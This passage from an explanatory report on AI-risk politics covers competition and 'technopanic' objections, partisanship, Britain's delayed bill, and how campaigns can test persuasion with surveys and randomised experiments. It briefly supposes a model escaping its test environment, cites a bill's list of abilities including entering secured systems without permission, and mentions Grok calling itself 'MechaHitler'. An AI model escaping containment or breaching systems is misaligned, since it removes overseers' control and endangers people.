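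The competition argument is much weaker against the bills with a real chance of passing. If a model escapes its test environment, reporting it to a regulator within a few days would not cost the company its lead, and the escape itself does not help the United States compete. Johnson answered these smaller measures with a different argument, that companies could regulate themselves. Legislators who switch between the two arguments can make any rule sound like a moratorium. An advocate can ask them which part of the bill would slow an American company, and by how much.

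Fear of China can also produce regulation, as it did in the Nvidia scandal. The Republicans most worried about Chinese AI were often the most eager to restrict what Nvidia could sell.

### The charge of technopanic

Other opponents say that alarm leads to bad law whether or not the danger is real. In 2008, the media scholar Alice Marwick used the word "technopanic" for the fear that sexual predators were using the social network MySpace to find children. At the height of that fear, in 2006, the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made many schools and libraries block social networking sites, but the bill died in the Senate. The policy analyst Adam Thierer later argued more generally that politicians and campaigners inflate threats from new technology, which leads to precautionary rules that prevent its benefits.

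Some of the bills of 2026 support this argument. The Sanders bill defines superintelligence by a list of abilities that includes speeding up AI research and entering secured systems without permission. If any one ability were enough, models that already exist would count as superintelligent, and if all were required, the ban might begin too late. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Neither idea is absurd, but a legislature that passed them in the week after an incident would probably get the details wrong.

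The laws that governments have passed fit the charge of haste less well. The main American rules on frontier AI are state laws about transparency, and Congress passed no such rules at the height of the alarm. Colorado's legislature passed the most troubled state law in 2024, when few people were paying attention, so it was not a product of panic. The governor signed it with stated reservations. The local limits on data centres are a better example of hasty law, though a 180-day pause is a fairly cautious response to a project that will stand for decades.

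Calling a fear a panic also doesn't show that it is mistaken. The MySpace bill was bad because its remedy didn't fit the harm, and legislators can check an AI bill for the same flaw without agreeing on how likely extinction is. They can also make mistakes in the law easier to correct. For example, the FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that may not identify the dangerous models in five years. Letting a regulator revise the threshold, or setting an expiry date that forces Congress to look again, would address much of Thierer's concern.

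### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Democrats ran against the technology industry in 2026 and won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points in a state that Trump had carried three times. Miller and colleagues describe similar campaigns in Texas, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", the word he has long used for climate change. Party leaders now give voters fairly clear cues about AI.

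Republicans below the president are much more divided. Hawley, Kennedy and Blackburn have all tried to restrict AI companies, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon spoke at the same event as Sanders in September. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's failed bill, won 69.5% of the vote in a primary against a sitting state senator, four months after the White House condemned his work. Many things decide a local primary, so this shows only that the condemnation did not ruin his chances. In November Democrats and Republicans in the House formed a caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. Republican voters don't follow Trump on data centres either, since most oppose having one nearby.

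The election may still have made cooperation harder. Stan reports that, in close races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Public First had supported some of them because they favoured safeguards, and a bill that needs Republican votes will not have theirs.

Advocates of AI regulation could lose bipartisan support, as advocates of climate policy did. In 2003 the Republican senator John McCain co-sponsored a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, and he still supported a cap as his party's presidential candidate in 2008. A year later only eight House Republicans voted for a similar bill, and it never came to a vote in the Senate. When Congress passed a major climate law in 2022, no Republicans voted for it. In 2025 Republicans ended or shortened many of its tax credits without any Democratic votes.

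Polarisation delayed a climate law until a single party controlled the presidency and both chambers, and it made the law easy to undo. AI safety could fare worse. Democrats passed the 2022 law by a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster but covers only taxes and spending. It can be used to subsidise wind farms, but almost certainly not to require testing of AI models. A party that wants such a requirement will therefore need votes from the other side, unless it wins 60 Senate seats or changes the Senate's rules.

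States offer a way around this, as they did on climate. Democrats will have 30 governors and took full control of six more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues. A few large states with strict laws could set the standard for companies that operate everywhere. Preemption therefore matters more than almost anything else in the federal bills, because a weak national law that overrides the states could leave advocates with less than they have now.

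### Britain's missing bill

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass nearly any law it wants, with no filibuster or presidential veto in the way. AI safety is also less partisan there. Sunak, a Conservative, held the summit, and Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

ControlAI, the non-profit that also sponsors online videos, has concentrated on legislators. Its staff meet them individually, explain the risk of extinction and ask them to support binding regulation in public. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had done so, including former ministers. This is impressive for a small organisation and suggests that politicians will discuss extinction seriously if somebody takes the time to explain it. But backbenchers risk very little by signing,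 and the list was well under a tenth of the size of the two houses.

The government had still not introduced its promised bill. Ministers control most of Parliament's time, and they wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with the Trump administration, which opposes such rules. Labour had the votes to pass a bill, unlike legislators in Washington who want a law, but its ministers did not expect waiting to hurt them politically. ControlAI's meetings could make more legislators sympathetic, but probably only pressure from voters or another incident would make the delay politically damaging.

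## Testing whether a campaign worked

A campaign can count its video views for free, but it has to survey viewers to learn whether they changed their minds. It also has to compare them with similar people who did not see the video to learn whether the video caused the change.

### From views to laws

Organizers of a campaign on AI risk can judge its success by at least six outcomes, ranging from the easiest to count to the one they ultimately want.

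| Outcome | How to measure it | Why success may end there |
|---|---|---|
| Views | The platform's own count | Viewers may leave early or forget |
| Recall | Ask people later what they saw | They may remember a claim and not believe it |
| Concern | Ask whether AI is a serious risk | They may care more about prices |
| Salience | Ask for the most important problems, without a list | They may think that nothing they do will help |
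| Action | Count signatures, calls and letters | Legislators may ignore them or lack the votes |
| Law | Read the statute | It may have passed for other reasons |

People can learn a fact from the news without changing their opinions. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, showed readers of Focus Online, a large German news site, copies of its front page with one story that was randomly either true or false. Of those who saw a true report that crime had fallen, 68.5% said it had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw a false report that it had risen. But the story barely changed how safe readers felt after dark or whether they supported facial recognition in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap gave similar results. One short news item is a weak attempt at persuasion,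 and Anand and colleagues asked their questions straight away. Still, campaigners who have taught people a fact can't assume that those people now want a law.

Concern can also be a poor guide to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which AI models talked to British adults for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants were more likely to sign than people who chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second. But the versions of the conversation that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight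 in the second.

With so few versions, those correlations can't rule out a fairly strong link. More tellingly, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who did not. A campaign that chooses its message by measuring concern may therefore choose the wrong one for a petition.

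### Surveys before and after

The simplest design asks people what they think, shows them something and asks them again. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven news items about AI in this way, with 50 Americans for each. It asked them to rank three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and checked whether AI featured more prominently in their answers afterwards. It did for 52% of those who got an item from *The Economist*, for 48% with items from CNN, CNBC and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*, and for about 30% with two from Fox News. Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. (The Observatory calls its first measure awareness, but it is closer to concern.)

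Percentages from 50 people are very uncertain. The margin of error for a share p among n people is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which for a share of 50% among 50 people is about 14 points in either direction. The gap between *The Economist* and CNN is two people. The gap between *The Economist* and Fox News is 22 points, slightly more than the 19-point margin for a difference between two groups of this size. But picking the highest and lowest of seven results makes a large gap more likely to arise by chance.

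The Observatory suggests that items from trusted outlets work better, but its items also differed in length, speaker and subject, so trust may not be the reason. *When Do Sources Persuade?* ran a fairer test. It kept the article the same, attributed it to an invented news outlet, and varied only how credible the outlet was made to seem. It found mixed evidence that credibility helps. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* found that unfamiliar outlets, once people are exposed to them, can influence opinion about as much as established ones.

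Without a control group, campaigners can also take credit for a change that was happening anyway. Before being shown anything, about 12.3% of the Observatory's participants in April 2023 named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9% in its first round in December 2022. (The Observatory describes this as growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%.) ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime. A group that campaigned during those four months and surveyed people before and after could have claimed credit for the whole rise.

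Wilson's pilot gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four texts. After about three minutes of reading, 79% reported more concern, but he had not surveyed them beforehand. He reports a medium-sized effect, but his figure (Cohen's f = 0.228) measures how much results differed between the four texts, not how much any of them changed readers' minds, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.179). The pilot was more useful as a cheap rehearsal. The 80 participants he recruited online cost $125.71.

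Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did better by asking the same people the same questions before and after a talk. Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk at Harvard in March 2026, and Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him in a conversation. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

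The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but 61% of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of another. The mean rose by about 6 points. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, which is too few to mean much.

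Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If those who left early were the least impressed, the results from the 89 who stayed overstate how persuasive the talk was. The organisers could have reduced the problem by emailing the second survey to everybody the next day, but respondents would have lost the anonymity that may have encouraged honest answers.

### Assigning people at random

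Random assignment solves the main problem with a before-and-after survey. If chance decides who reads a warning and who reads something else, the two groups will be alike on average except for what they read, and a news story that breaks during the study will affect both.

Testing whether a campaign worked requires many more people than most campaigns expect. Suppose half of the control group supports a law and the campaign hopes to raise that share by 5 percentage points among the people it reaches. An 80% chance of detecting that rise, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 1,568 people in each group. Detecting a rise half as large would take four times as many people. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, 97 people read the frightening articles. A comparison of two groups of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points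 or more. Asking each person before and after, as Hou and colleagues did, makes a small study more sensitive.

Researchers can also undo the benefit of random assignment by dropping people afterwards. Hou and colleagues excluded participants who failed a comprehension test on what they had read, which removed 3% of those who got the frightening articles but 19% of those who got the version about language models without human-like descriptions. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in how carefully they read to begin with. It is safer to test attention before the groups receive different material, and then keep everyone in the analysis.

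### An experiment on the news itself

Message tests start with people who have already agreed to read something. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) tested whether ordinary news coverage makes people talk about an issue. This is hard to establish because journalists write about what their readers are already discussing, so they persuaded news outlets to randomize when some articles came out.

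The experiment took years of negotiation and involved 48 mostly small American outlets, some of them only in trial runs. Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs, and a group of two to five outlets volunteered.
2. The outlets agreed on a specific subject within that area, and their journalists wrote articles on it as they normally would.
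3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news.
4. They chose one of the two weeks at random. The outlets published the articles in that week, usually on the Tuesday, and behaved as usual in the other.
5. The researchers compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks.

The experiment ran for 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016. On the first day, the articles increased posts in the policy area by 19.4%. Over the week they produced 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume, or an increase of about 10% for the whole week. The number of people posting also rose, so the effect did not come only from the same enthusiasts posting more. The balance of opinion moved 2.3 points in the direction of the articles.

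This is the best evidence for campaigners that a few small outlets publishing together can start a national discussion. The researchers tended to choose quiet weeks, though, and the effect might have been smaller in weeks with more competing news. None of the 11 areas was AI. The experiment also measured only public expression, so it can't show whether the posts changed what voters thought important or what Congress did.

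### Volunteers, polite answers and fading

Self-selection means the people in a study chose to take part and differ from those who did not. At the Harvard event, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement before the talk. In polls that used the same sentence, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The talk may have changed its audience's views, but few other people would have chosen to attend.

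Paying a random sample to read a message only partly shows whether a campaign would work. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Paid studies mostly measure acceptance. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 and tested them after every article, giving them incentives to read closely that newspaper readers don't have. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* found that unfamiliar outlets have limited influence more because people avoid them than because people resist what they publish.

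Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to hear, which was a risk in Wilson's pilot. A control group helps only if its members can't tell that they are the control, so they need something to read too. A survey about several public issues hides its purpose better than one about AI alone. Counting real signatures also helps, because signing is a bigger commitment than ticking a box, although some people will sign to be polite.

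Most of these studies measured opinions within an hour of the message, when any effect was likely to be greatest. Wardle (2026) similarly criticises research on using AI to correct false beliefs for mostly treating persuasion as a short-term change of attitude. In King, Schneer and White's experiment, the number of extra Twitter posts had fallen to about zero by the sixth day. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised the timing and amount of a governor's television advertising and found that it strongly affected voters' preferences, but that the effects soon disappeared.

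*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study by Hackenburg and others, found that about 40% of a conversation's effect on opinions remained after a month. A campaign that relies on videos will probably keep less than that, because a video can't answer a viewer's own objections. The campaign can only find out how much remains by surveying people again.

### The cost of persuading someone with a video

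Supporters of AI safety videos have tried to calculate how much attention the videos get per dollar. Abramovitch (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, multiplied each channel's views by the length of the videos and the share that people watched, then by weights for how important the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how far he agreed with that message. He estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 of these "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote a video buys about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar, not counting the cost of making the video. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an advertisement for a programme that trains people to make such videos, gives a figure of about 120 minutes per dollar.

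The weights are guesses, as Abramovitch acknowledges, and the data were also unreliable. One creator replied that the estimate for his channel should have been 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18, because his short videos had about ten times the viewing time and a third of the cost that Abramovitch had assumed. Abramovitch stood by his cost estimate because it included unpaid work. The creator also doubted that people watch 33% of a typical podcast, and put the figure for his own most popular ones at 12%.

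*Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* (2025), by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives more reliable figures for the first two long videos on the charity's YouTube channel. The first, about the AI 2027 scenario, cost around $160,000 including staff time and had 8.9 million views. The second, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost around $174,000 and had 2.7 million views. The charity says it has no good data on who watches or whether they behave differently afterwards.

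Estimating the cost of a persuaded person from the cost of a minute requires guesses. The table uses optimistic guesses for the first video and cautious ones for the second. "Persuaded" here means that someone is concerned about AI a month after watching the video and would not have been without it.

| Step | First video, hopeful | Second video, cautious | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $160,000 | $174,000 | Reported, with staff time estimated |
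| Minutes watched | 84 million | 25.1 million | Reported (as hours) |
| Cost per minute | 0.19 cents | 0.69 cents | Calculated |
| Different people watching | 5.9 million | 1.8 million | Guess: 1.5 views per person |
| Cost per person reached | 2.7 cents | 9.7 cents | Calculated |
| Share who become concerned | 5% | 1% | Guess |
| Share of those still concerned after a month | 40% | 10% | Guess |
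| Cost per person persuaded | $1.35 | $97 | Calculated |

The second result is about 72 times the first. The difference in cost per person reached accounts for a factor of less than four, and the two guesses about persuasion account for a factor of 20, so more precise data on viewing would do little to narrow the range. The German news stories persuaded almost nobody to change their policy preferences. If the video persuades nobody, the money spent on it is wasted, however low the price per minute.

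The first video was also a surprise hit. Its makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, and at 50,000, each view would have cost $3.20 instead of 1.8 cents. They also had help from a newsletter with 500,000 subscribers, which most campaigns lack. A funder deciding whether to pay for the next video should consider all the earlier ones, including those that hardly anyone watched.

Instead of guessing how many viewers become concerned, a campaign could run a randomised test, starting with the script. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, found that people were more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw it on video, but that video was only slightly more persuasive than text. A script that persuades nobody as text probably won't do much better as a video.

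### A test for a small campaign

A campaign could test its material properly for around $11,000 at Wilson's price of about $1.57 per respondent, if four in five people return for a second survey.

1. Before collecting any data, publish the main question, the smallest effect that would justify the campaign's costs, and the result that would count as failure.
2. Recruit 4,000 adults for a survey on public issues. Ask them to name the country's most important problems, and then how far they agree with several statements, one of which is that AI requires regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has suitable wording, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).
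3. Show half of them, chosen at random, the campaign's video or article. Show the rest something equally long on another subject.
4. Offer everyone a real form for writing to their legislator about AI, and count only the messages that people send.
5. After a month, invite everyone back and repeat the questions without mentioning the campaign.
6. Let somebody outside the campaign analyse the answers, and publish them whatever they are.

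Suppose the main outcome is the share of people who answer 6 or 7 on regulation after a month, and the campaign has decided it needs a gain of 5 points. With 1,600 people left in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points. If the group that saw the material is less than 1.5 points ahead, a true gain of 5 points is very unlikely and the material has failed. If it is more than 3.5 points ahead, the material very probably had some effect. A result in between is inconclusive. A campaign with a quarter of the money could test 400 people per group, but would reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more.

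The messages to legislators need a separate standard. If 2% of the control group write to their legislators, a test of this size would probably detect a rise to 4%. If people become more concerned but no more of them write, the material has failed as a way to put pressure on politicians. The first survey's open question will measure whether more people name AI as an important problem, but probably too few will name it for the survey to detect a small change.

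This tests the material on people paid to look at it, so the campaign also needs to test whether the material can reach anyone else. It could list 20 pairs of similar towns and toss a coin for each pair to decide which town gets its leaflets, advertisements and letters to the local paper this month. The other town gets them next month, so the comparison costs almost nothing. At the end of the first month, the campaign counts petition signatures per resident in all 40 towns. If its work made no difference, the town that got the material first would be ahead in 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. If the count is below 15, the campaign may still have had a small effect, but it has no good evidence of one and should change its approach before paying for a larger drive.
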